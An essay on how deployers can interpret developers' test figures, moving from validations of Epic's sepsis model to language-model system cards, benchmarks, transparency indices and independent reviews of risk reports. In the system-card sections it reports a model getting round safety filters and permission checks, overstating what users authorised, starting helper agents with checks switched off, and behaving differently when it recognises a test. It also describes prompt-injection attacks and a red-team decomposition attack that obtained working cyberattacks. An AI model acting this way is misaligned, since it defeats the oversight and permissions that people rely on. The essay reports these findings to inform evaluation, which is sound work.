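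The first version also used antibiotics as an input. Once a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the score could rise, and the model would get credit for a prediction the doctor had in effect already made. Researchers call this label leakage. To estimate its effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used mainly vital signs, nursing scores and patient history. Between the middle and bottom rows of the table, the simple model's AUC fell by 0.09 and that of Epic's model by 0.15. Some of the drop is due to having less data, since patients had far fewer orders on file at that stage. The extra 0.06 is better evidence that Epic's model relied on doctors' decisions. Bennett and colleagues had found a sign of this in the Colorado study in 2019, where the score typically reached the cut-off seven hours after the first lactate test.

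The result also depends on which patients are in the test. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the first version did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.89 for the revised model across all encounters, but 68 percent of those were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. People well enough to go home are easy to tell apart from people with sepsis, so including them raises the AUC without making the alerts any better for a nurse on a ward.

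### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan conclusions on several grounds. It told MedCity News that the researchers had ignored the analysis and fine-tuning that a hospital must do before using the model. This objection has some merit, because a hospital takes a risk when it uses a purchased score without checking it. But Dutta and colleagues describe the first version's coefficients as static, so fine-tuning would presumably have meant changing the cut-off or how staff respond to alerts, and neither affects the AUC.

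The company also said that Michigan's cut-off was low and would naturally produce false alarms. But the cut-off of 6 was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher one would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds missed at 6.

On transparency, Epic replied that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. A careful buyer could therefore have seen that antibiotics were among the inputs, but could not have worked out how the model would perform on its own patients. As evidence that the model worked, Epic cited the Colorado study, which an Epic employee had co-written. In that study, the model beat the hospitals' existing warning score, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.62. This result counts in the model's favour, because a hospital deciding what to buy should compare a model with what it already has.

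Epic also pointed to a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A poor AUC matters much less if alerts save lives, but the evidence that they do is thin. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that the model improved outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44 percent. That study identified sepsis by billing codes, and they warn that staff who are watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

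The first version mostly did poorly in later tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported a sensitivity of 14.7 percent, a PPV of 7.6 percent and a median warning time of zero minutes. In a review reported by TechTarget, researchers at Northwell Health put the model's average AUC at 0.65.

### The revised model

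Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). It released version 2 in 2022. The new model combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Epic said this definition did not exist when it built the first model. The new model still uses medication as an input.

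The largest test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had retrained the model and put it into use.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate among patients counted | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
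| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 (the researchers got these figures in a Microsoft Teams meeting), so this time the results supported the developer's claim. Version 2 also beat version 1 at every site, and its AUC fell only slightly when predictions had to come before the doctors' first orders. But part of the apparent improvement since 2021 comes from the change in testing, because version 1 also scored higher than the earlier 0.63 on these patients and with this definition, at 0.65 to 0.84.

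The differences between sites show that adjusting for the base rate may not be enough to translate a developer's figures to another hospital. Michigan's base rate was more than twice MetroHealth's, which should have given it the higher PPV, but its PPV was lower. An alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 15 at MetroHealth and by about 3.5 at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than the more complicated ones they develop in hospital. A cut-off copied from another hospital could also perform badly, since the score that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another.

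Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left patients who developed sepsis before then out of these figures. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60 percent of the remaining cases means catching about 42 percent of all cases.

Because the alerts were live, they may also have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that define a case under Sepsis-3, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The rate of sepsis didn't rise after the switch, so the effect probably wasn't large. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running a locally trained version silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Its AUC of 0.89 was slightly above the vendor's range. They report no significant loss of performance before treatment, which is true for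 blood cultures and antibiotics under Sepsis-3, but the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test.

Even the good results may overstate the model's accuracy, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Researchers usually judge the model by each patient's highest score, but staff have to deal with alerts hour by hour. At Tufts Medicine, near Boston, the usual method gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. One reason for the gap is that patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm.

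Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour silence, the AUC dropped to 0.53, because an early false alarm could suppress a correct one later. Tufts was using the version without local training, and retraining would probably have helped. The hour-by-hour result is also much lower than the 0.75 to 0.86 that the other two groups found when they judged individual predictions over the next 8 or 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUCs for each hour of the stay, so their result excludes any accuracy the model gained from sepsis being most common soon after arrival. This may account for some of the difference.

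By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Other purchased models

The poor results of the first version of one company's product don't show how often purchased models disappoint. Researchers had good reason to study a model used in so many hospitals, and dramatic failures are easier to publish. The causes of the gap are more likely to apply to other models. Any developer may train on a convenient proxy for the real outcome, as Epic did with billing codes, or include an input that reveals what the user already suspects. The second version also shows that a developer's figures can be about right when the developer and deployer use the same definition and the deployer retrains the model on its own data.

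Hospitals were unusually well placed to test the sepsis predictor. Their software stored timestamped scores, the same records showed who developed sepsis, usually within days, and university hospitals employ people who can do the analysis. Some other deployers have to create outcome data before they can test a model. A hospital that buys a tool for summarising records has no data on which allergies the summaries left out. A lender learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have.

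## What developers of language models test, and what deployers need to know

Epic built its sepsis model for one purpose, so the company and the hospitals could use the same kind of figure when they argued about its performance. A general-purpose language model has thousands of uses, and no developer can report an error rate for each. Developers instead report many other figures, mostly in a system card, a published account of a model's tests, limits and safeguards.

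Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on such a model. Customers upload photos and documents and ask, in English or Spanish, what their policy covers. The assistant can look up records and approve small payments. The insurer needs to know how many customers in a thousand get wrong advice and how often one customer's data reaches someone else. It also needs to know whether the Spanish answers are worse than the English ones, and what the assistant does with its access to payments.

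### The figures in one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is over 200 pages long and covers one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted individuals and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

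| What Anthropic tested | Result | Unit and conditions | Bearing on the insurer's four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | Could help make a known weapon, but falls short of replacing the experts needed for a new one | A judgement based on exercises with people and on automated tests | None |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 94.67% harmless responses on the bare interface, 99.53% on claude.ai | Share of single harmful prompts, in seven languages, without production safeguards | Slight |
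| Refusal of harmless requests | 0% on the bare interface, 0.34% on claude.ai | Share of single prompts on sensitive subjects, same conditions | Some, since claims can involve injury, drugs or suicide |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Anthropic's most robust model up to then | Attacks in an outside benchmark | Strong, for leaks and payments |
| Misaligned behaviour | Worked around controls in under 0.01% of cases | Share of monitored responses in Anthropic's internal use | Some, for payments |
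| Benchmark scores | Ahead of its predecessors on most tests | Fixed sets of tasks in coding, science, law, office work and other fields | Some, mainly from the legal and office tasks |

Developers use measurements to support classifications such as the weapons result. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an exercise from the next card in which participants had 16 hours for a scientific task with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's classification but complains that nobody outside the company can tell how high the estimate would have to be to change it.

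The refusal figures depend heavily on the setup. On the bare interface, the model gets only the harmful request. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, it also gets a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that goes with every request. Adding those instructions cut Fable 5.1's failure rate from 5.33 percent to 0.47 percent. It also reversed the model's ranking against Anthropic's Opus 5. Fable 5.1 failed more often on the bare interface (5.3 percent against 3.7) but less often on claude.ai (0.5 percent against 1.5). An insurer choosing between the two models would rank them differently depending on the setup, and neither set of figures describes the insurer's own product, because the insurer will write its own system prompt.

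Developers and deployers can also disagree about what counts as harmful. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the bare interface came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model refused to give an injection dose but then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and counted many such answers as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. A charity that runs a needle exchange might count the same answers as successes.

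Anthropic ran these refusal tests without the live filters and monitoring that it uses in production. The filters can lower a model's performance on ordinary work. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, cites a footnote in which Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower because of its cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A buyer of Fable 5.1 who relied on the Mythos 5.1 score would overestimate its performance.

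### The insurer's four questions

The figures closest to "wrong advice per thousand claims" are those for factual errors. Anthropic asked the model factual questions that it had to answer from memory. Compared with Mythos 5, it declined to answer less often and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was about the same. If the net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, a model that gets 600 questions in a thousand right and 100 wrong scores the same as one that gets 680 right and 180 wrong. An insurer may much prefer the first, because a customer who hears "I don't know" can ask a person, while one who is wrongly told that a flood is covered may act on it.

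Even an exact error rate on those questions wouldn't predict how often the claims assistant is wrong, because the assistant answers from a policy document it is given. To estimate that, the insurer has to run past claims through the assistant and have claims staff mark the answers. If 10 answers in a sample of 1,000 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 5 and 18 wrong answers per thousand claims.

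Leaks can come from prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A fraudster could hide such instructions in a repair bill. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5 percent for its predecessor. They never succeeded in 129 scenarios with a web browser.

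These figures matter to the insurer, but they are rates per attack. If 200 fraudsters a year each tried 15 times and the 2 percent held, about four would succeed. Anthropic can't know how many fraudsters the insurer attracts or what data the assistant can reach. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent. Anthropic got that result with its own software, which may handle documents differently from the insurer's. The assistant could also leak data without an attacker, for instance by looking up the wrong Mr García, and a prompt injection test wouldn't detect that kind of leak.

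The card is a poor guide to how well the model would serve this insurer in Spanish. Anthropic tested refusals in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but not Spanish. Even a French insurer would learn little more from the headline rate, which pools all seven languages. If Anthropic used the same number of prompts in each, rates of 99 percent in six languages and 69 percent in the other would average almost the same as the headline rate. The card also includes two multilingual benchmarks, but they use multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right option in Spanish may still explain an exclusion clause badly. Anthropic warns that "output quality varies by language".

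Much of the testing of models with tools concerns users with bad intentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports tests of whether the model will help attack a computer system. Of the models tested, it helped most often with legitimate and borderline security work and refused malicious requests least often. The insurer is more worried about a well-meaning customer and a payment that should not have been made.

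Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use comes closer. It caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It also caught the model starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. If the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day and each takes 20 responses, the same rate would mean fewer than two such events a day. But Anthropic's staff presumably do very different work. The figure also includes only what the monitoring caught, and it leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as paying a claim twice.

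### What the tests cover and whether they measure it

The card's contents list gives a rough idea of a developer's priorities. The assessment of misaligned behaviour takes up 49 pages and the model's welfare 27. The two multilingual benchmarks take up about two pages, and no section covers leaks of customer data. Anthropic wrote much of the card to support its own decision about releasing the model, so this emphasis isn't necessarily a fault.

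Outside testing can have the same focus. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but the agreement covered the model's ability to do AI research and development. OpenAI likewise compared two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and Sol, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Astra got about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. An insurer can infer that Astra probably behaves better than Sol on coding tasks like OpenAI's, and perhaps elsewhere.

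Piorkowski and colleagues describe one line of research that produces lists of AI risks, which run from ten entries to thousands, and another that produces benchmarks for particular risks. They found little work on the step between, deciding which of the listed risks matter for a given use. Without that step, the insurer may well choose tests based on what is available.

A test can also measure something narrower than its name suggests. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell within the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of danger. It called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and the people being influenced were simulated. The refusal tests also use simulated users in long conversations, with an older Claude model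 playing each user from a written description. Anthropic grades each risk area with a separate rubric and warns against comparing scores between areas, so a buyer who sees 84 percent in one area and 95 percent in another can't conclude that the model is safer in the second.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmark scores measure how often a model is right on a single try. An insurer also wants to know whether two customers with the same claim will get the same correct answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped 544 questions into 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

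They collected six answers to each question and calculated the probability that four answers drawn from the six would all be right. Under this severe standard, a question with five right answers out of six scores only a third, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, which is the probability that all 16 answers are right.

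The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on one try, but their average score for consistency was 85.8 percent. Small differences between models on one try were also larger on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

Some drop is inevitable when a test requires 16 successes in a row. If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. The best models did much better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only some of the time. A deployer who runs a set of test claims once will find the errors that always happen but may miss the intermittent ones, which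 can turn up later.

Testing variants of a question also matters. In most of the families where one of the top 12 models made any mistake, it failed on only one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. An insurer that tests the assistant on one typical windscreen claim therefore learns little about how it would handle the same kind of claim with the details in another order.

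The settings also affect the result. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and less reasoning generally costs less. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6 percent for consistency at its highest setting and 35.3 percent at a low one. For some other models, including Gemini 4 Neon, the setting made almost no difference. An insurer that picks a model by its best score and then turns the setting down to save money could get a much less reliable assistant.

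About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The nine most consistent models scored between 83 and 97 percent on families of questions with only text, but between 64 and 89 percent on those with images. The scores on questions with images are more relevant to an insurer that gets photographs of dented cars.

Kelly and colleagues also found that Claude Fable 5.1 refused 1.9 percent of the time on these harmless puzzles, while Anthropic's card gives a refusal rate of 0 percent on the bare interface for harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Kelly and colleagues counted a response blocked by the provider's safety systems as a refusal, and Anthropic probably tested without its production filters, which would explain the difference. Customers of the paid interface get the model with its filters on, but the refusal rate on insurance claims could be much higher or lower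 than 1.9 percent because the refusals were concentrated in a few families of puzzles.

None of these percentages is an estimate of the error rate in ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, which makes the test harder than a random sample of easy questions. But a person can answer most of them in about a minute, and a disputed claim takes much longer. The models answered without tools and in a single exchange. Individual human testers got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on one try. People did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on images, while models did the reverse. An insurer's existing checks probably target the mistakes that claims staff make, and might miss the error when a model misreads a number plate but reasons correctly from what it read.

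### Tests that the model recognises

A test is a good guide to use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Language models can often tell from a prompt that someone is testing them, and if they behave better when they do, the results will be too favourable. Suppose a model treats a share *r* of test cases as tests. It misbehaves at rate *a* when it does and at rate *b* when it doesn't. The tester then measures

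measured rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

If, for example, *r* is 90 percent, *a* is zero and *b* is 1 percent, the measured rate is 0.1 percent. A model that never mistook real use for a test would then misbehave in 1 percent of real uses, 10 times the measured rate. Recognition, however common, does not distort the measurement if *a* and *b* are equal, or if the model suspects a test just as often in real use.

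These numbers are invented. Real values for *a* and *b* are hard to get because a tester would have to know in each case whether the model had recognised the test. Anthropic has tried to measure how often recognition affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how investigators with tools for reading a model's internal state examined transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2. A judge then scored how strongly the idea of a test was connected to what the model did. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the score was high enough to indicate that the idea had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. A buyer therefore knows that the audit results may be inaccurate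 but can't correct them.

OpenAI acknowledges test awareness as a limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Whether the model recognises a test matters more to the insurer for some failures than for others. A model that can't read a number plate in a test won't be able to read one in use, so recognition should hardly affect errors of ability. It could affect conduct, such as whether the assistant stays within a payment limit. The insurer has an advantage over the developer here because it can test the real product on real past claims, with nothing in the prompt to suggest a test. It would still be hard to prove that the model hadn't recognised the test.

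### The safety of a model and the safety of a system

Some of the evidence above supports a more radical view, that only a system in use can be safe or unsafe, and not a model by itself. Piorkowski and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that even a tendency built into the model, such as making things up, has to be interpreted in the context of its use.

Anthropic's own results support this view well. In simulated long conversations about child safety, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 84 percent of them on the bare interface and in all of them on claude.ai, although the weights were identical. Anthropic encourages developers who use the interface to write safeguards into their own system prompts, in effect asking them to supply part of the safety.

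An attack by the contractor Trajectory Labs shows another reason why the model may be the wrong place to look. Its testers spent about 74 hours trying to get working cyberattacks out of Fable 5.1 and never succeeded with that model alone. In ten sessions they split the job into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack, after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. No single request to Fable 5.1 was clearly harmful, so a better-behaved model would have had little to refuse. (Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without its help.)

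Some hazards come with the model, whichever product uses it. If a model can guide someone through making a dangerous virus, the harm doesn't depend on whether the guidance came from an insurer's website or a tutoring app. The victims have no connection to either, and no insurer has virus experts or the licence to hire some for a 16-hour exercise. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an organisation take on a risk assessment task when it has the information and ability to do it, or has substantially more of them than others in the supply chain. By this rule, the developer should assess weapons risks.

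Piorkowski and colleagues accept part of this reply. They write that some risks remain inherent to the model even when fine-tuning, filters or a new use makes them more or less relevant. If a developer has measured such a risk, deployers needn't all measure it again.

The two positions are mostly about different quantities, so they conflict less than they seem to. A model's abilities are a property of its weights, and a developer can measure them without knowing who the customers are. The likelihood and severity of harm also depend on who has access, which filters are running and what the model is connected to. This is true even for weapons, where Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the same knowledge of biology and controls the danger by deciding who gets access to each model. The argument for developer testing is therefore strong for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't extend to wrong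 advice about flood cover, where the insurer has more of the relevant information.

Under the rule, prompt injection is a matter for both organisations. The developer can measure how often hidden instructions work on the model in a standard setup, and it can pay skilled attackers to try. The insurer decides whether the assistant may approve payments, up to what amount, and whether a person has to confirm them. A 2 percent success rate is tolerable if a fraudster can get at most 50 euros, but probably not if the maximum is 50,000 euros.

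## What developers disclose about their methods, and what they withhold

A deployer can often convert a developer's figure into one for its own use if the developer publishes enough about how it got the figure. To recalculate the figure fully, the deployer needs the following.

| Information | What the deployer does with it |
|---|---|
| The test cases, or at least their number, their source and the share with the condition | Compares them with its own cases and adjusts for the base rate |
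| The definition of a failure, with the grading rules | Drops failures that don't matter to it and looks for harms that nobody counted |
| Right and wrong answers of each kind at every threshold | Picks the cut-off that suits its own costs |
| The same counts by subgroup | Reweights them to match its own customers |
| The number of attempts at each case | Works out the margin of error and how often repeated use will fail |
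| The system prompt, filters and settings during the test | Checks whether its own product will run under similar conditions |
| The exact version | Checks whether the figures belong to the model it is buying |

A developer that has run a test has most of this on file, but leaving out a single item can block the calculation. Suppose a vendor reports that its infection alarm has a sensitivity of 90 percent and an accuracy of 94 percent, and doesn't mention how many of the test patients had an infection. A hospital where 1 percent of patients are infected wants to know what share of its alarms will be correct (the PPV). For that it needs the specificity, which it can work out from the accuracy only if it knows the base rate *p* in the test:

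accuracy = *Se* × *p* + *Sp* × (1 − *p*), so *Sp* = (accuracy − *Se* × *p*) / (1 − *p*)

If 20 percent of the test patients had an infection, the specificity is 95 percent and the hospital's PPV will be about 15 percent. If half of them did, the specificity is 98 percent and the PPV about 31 percent. If 60 percent did, the test produced no false alarms, and every alarm at the hospital should be correct. The vendor's two figures are therefore compatible with any PPV from about 13 to 100 percent. To work out its PPV, the hospital needs only one more number, the share of test patients who had an infection, which the vendor knows and could print in its brochure without revealing much.

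### From model cards to a transparency index

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues asked for most of the items in the table when they proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document, published with a trained model, that covers its intended uses, test data, metrics, decision thresholds, and separate results for different groups of people. Their examples were a smile detector for photographs and a model that scores how toxic a comment is, each with a single task that a short card could cover. Developers of large language models now publish far longer system cards, but these don't always include the items on the older list. For example, the refusal rate for Claude Fable 5.1 is pooled across languages, while Mitchell and colleagues would presumably have wanted a separate rate for each.

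*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. Each company received one point for each of 100 indicators that its public information satisfied. Of the indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model (mainly data and computing power), 30 cover the model, its tests and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Each company could then contest its score.

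The average was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney got 14.

| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that wrote their own report | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated since 2024. The averages alone are weak evidence for this, because the researchers changed most of the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the revised ones were stricter. The changes at individual companies are more informative. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points under the new indicators, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral had stopped writing its own report, which may explain some of its fall, but Anthropic had stopped too. Some companies also withheld information they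 had previously published. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. Wan and colleagues counted an evaluation as reproducible only if the company had released the code and prompts. They also found that no company adequately measured and disclosed train-test overlap, the share of test questions that were also in the training data. Other indicators cover whether companies provide a change log and disclose the quantization of the model that customers get. Quantization means storing the weights with less precision to make the model cheaper to run. If it isn't disclosed, a customer could unknowingly be using a slightly different model from the one in the published tests.

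Two groups of indicators cover what happens after release. The five on downstream mitigations include whether the developer supplies or recommends defences against attacks for those who build on the model, extra safeguards for business customers, and documentation on responsible use. The seven on post-deployment monitoring include whether the developer discloses security incidents and misuse, summarises user feedback, and pays outsiders who find flaws. OpenAI got the point for paying such bounties, but Anthropic did not. Both groups belong to the 36 indicators on use and effects, on which companies averaged 17.8 points. Wan and colleagues found companies especially secretive about how people use their models and what effects this has, which leaves deployers little chance to learn from failures at other customers.

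A company can score well on the index without disclosing enough for a deployer to recompute its results. None of the 100 definitions mentions results by subgroup or the number of attempts. A company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it, or by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. The scores cover the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced several times.

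### What reviewers found in the private version

Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one, and METR, the independent evaluator, has been able to compare the two. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) uses the internal version to assess Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions.

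Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

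That matters for any figure that comes out of monitoring. The insurer's estimate of fewer than two worked-around controls a day, for instance, came from the monitoring figure in the system card for Fable 5.1. To allow for missed cases, the insurer would have to adjust it:

true rate = detected rate / share of cases caught

If the monitoring catches every case, the insurer's estimate stands. If it catches one in five, the limit rises from two events a day to ten. A deployer needs some idea of the share caught, and the withheld examples seem to have been relevant to just that. (The system card came out after the risk report, so the monitoring may have improved in between.)

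Anthropic could have vetoed this review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication. They describe their work as relatively lightweight, since the internal report was their only source.

A second review, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, found a subtler difference between the public and private versions of the company's report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's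 Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would probably have left most readers thinking that the company was safely below 2. A hospital would be in the same position if a vendor promised an error rate "below 1 percent" when its estimate was 0.98 percent, with a margin of error extending well above 1. The hospital would need both the estimate and the margin to decide how far to trust the promise.

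An outside reader can also catch plain mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey about what its model could do. One answer matters in a small survey, and METR also criticised the sample size. If 20 people answer and none says yes, the true share could still be as high as 14 percent. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

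In all three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its objections were about how well the evidence supported that conclusion. The agreement counts in Anthropic's favour, although a conclusion that held because the models weren't capable enough may not hold for their successors.

### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

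Developers can withhold a great deal for commercial reasons. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The team's main statistical estimate was that scores on a capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader would want to know which analysis to believe, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company told them it was removing confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

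This is a reasonable argument for hiding how a company trains its models. It is a much weaker argument for hiding the items a deployer needs, nearly all of which describe the test. A competitor gains little from learning that a test had 800 cases, that 60 of them were in Spanish and that a misspelt street name counted as an error. IBM's score of 95 is some evidence that a company can disclose far more and stay in business, though IBM has less to lose because it isn't competing to build the most capable model. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places in the index, yet one company had declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for such companies.

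Developers have a good security reason to withhold the exact wording of an attack that gets past a filter, or a list of the actions that monitoring misses. An overall success rate is much less useful to an attacker, who can test whether an attack works. The deployer mostly needs rates, counts and a general description of the attacks, which a developer can usually publish without revealing how to carry them out. The decision is harder for information that both the insurer and a fraudster would want, such as which kinds of document are best at hiding instructions from the model.

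Publishing test questions can also ruin the test. The questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then remember the answers. If a share *c* of the questions was in the training data, the model gets all of those right, and it gets a share *a* of the rest right, then

measured score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

With *c* at 20 percent and *a* at 70 percent, the model scores 76 percent, so a buyer would expect 24 errors in 100 new questions when the real number is 30. A buyer who knew *c* could correct for this. The risk of inflated scores is a reason to keep questions secret, but it is also a reason to publish the overlap, which none of the 13 companies did adequately. Secrecy also protects a test only from other developers. The buyer still has to trust that the company that wrote the questions kept them out of training. A developer worried about leaks could publish a few sample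 questions, the grading rules and the counts, and keep the remaining questions private.

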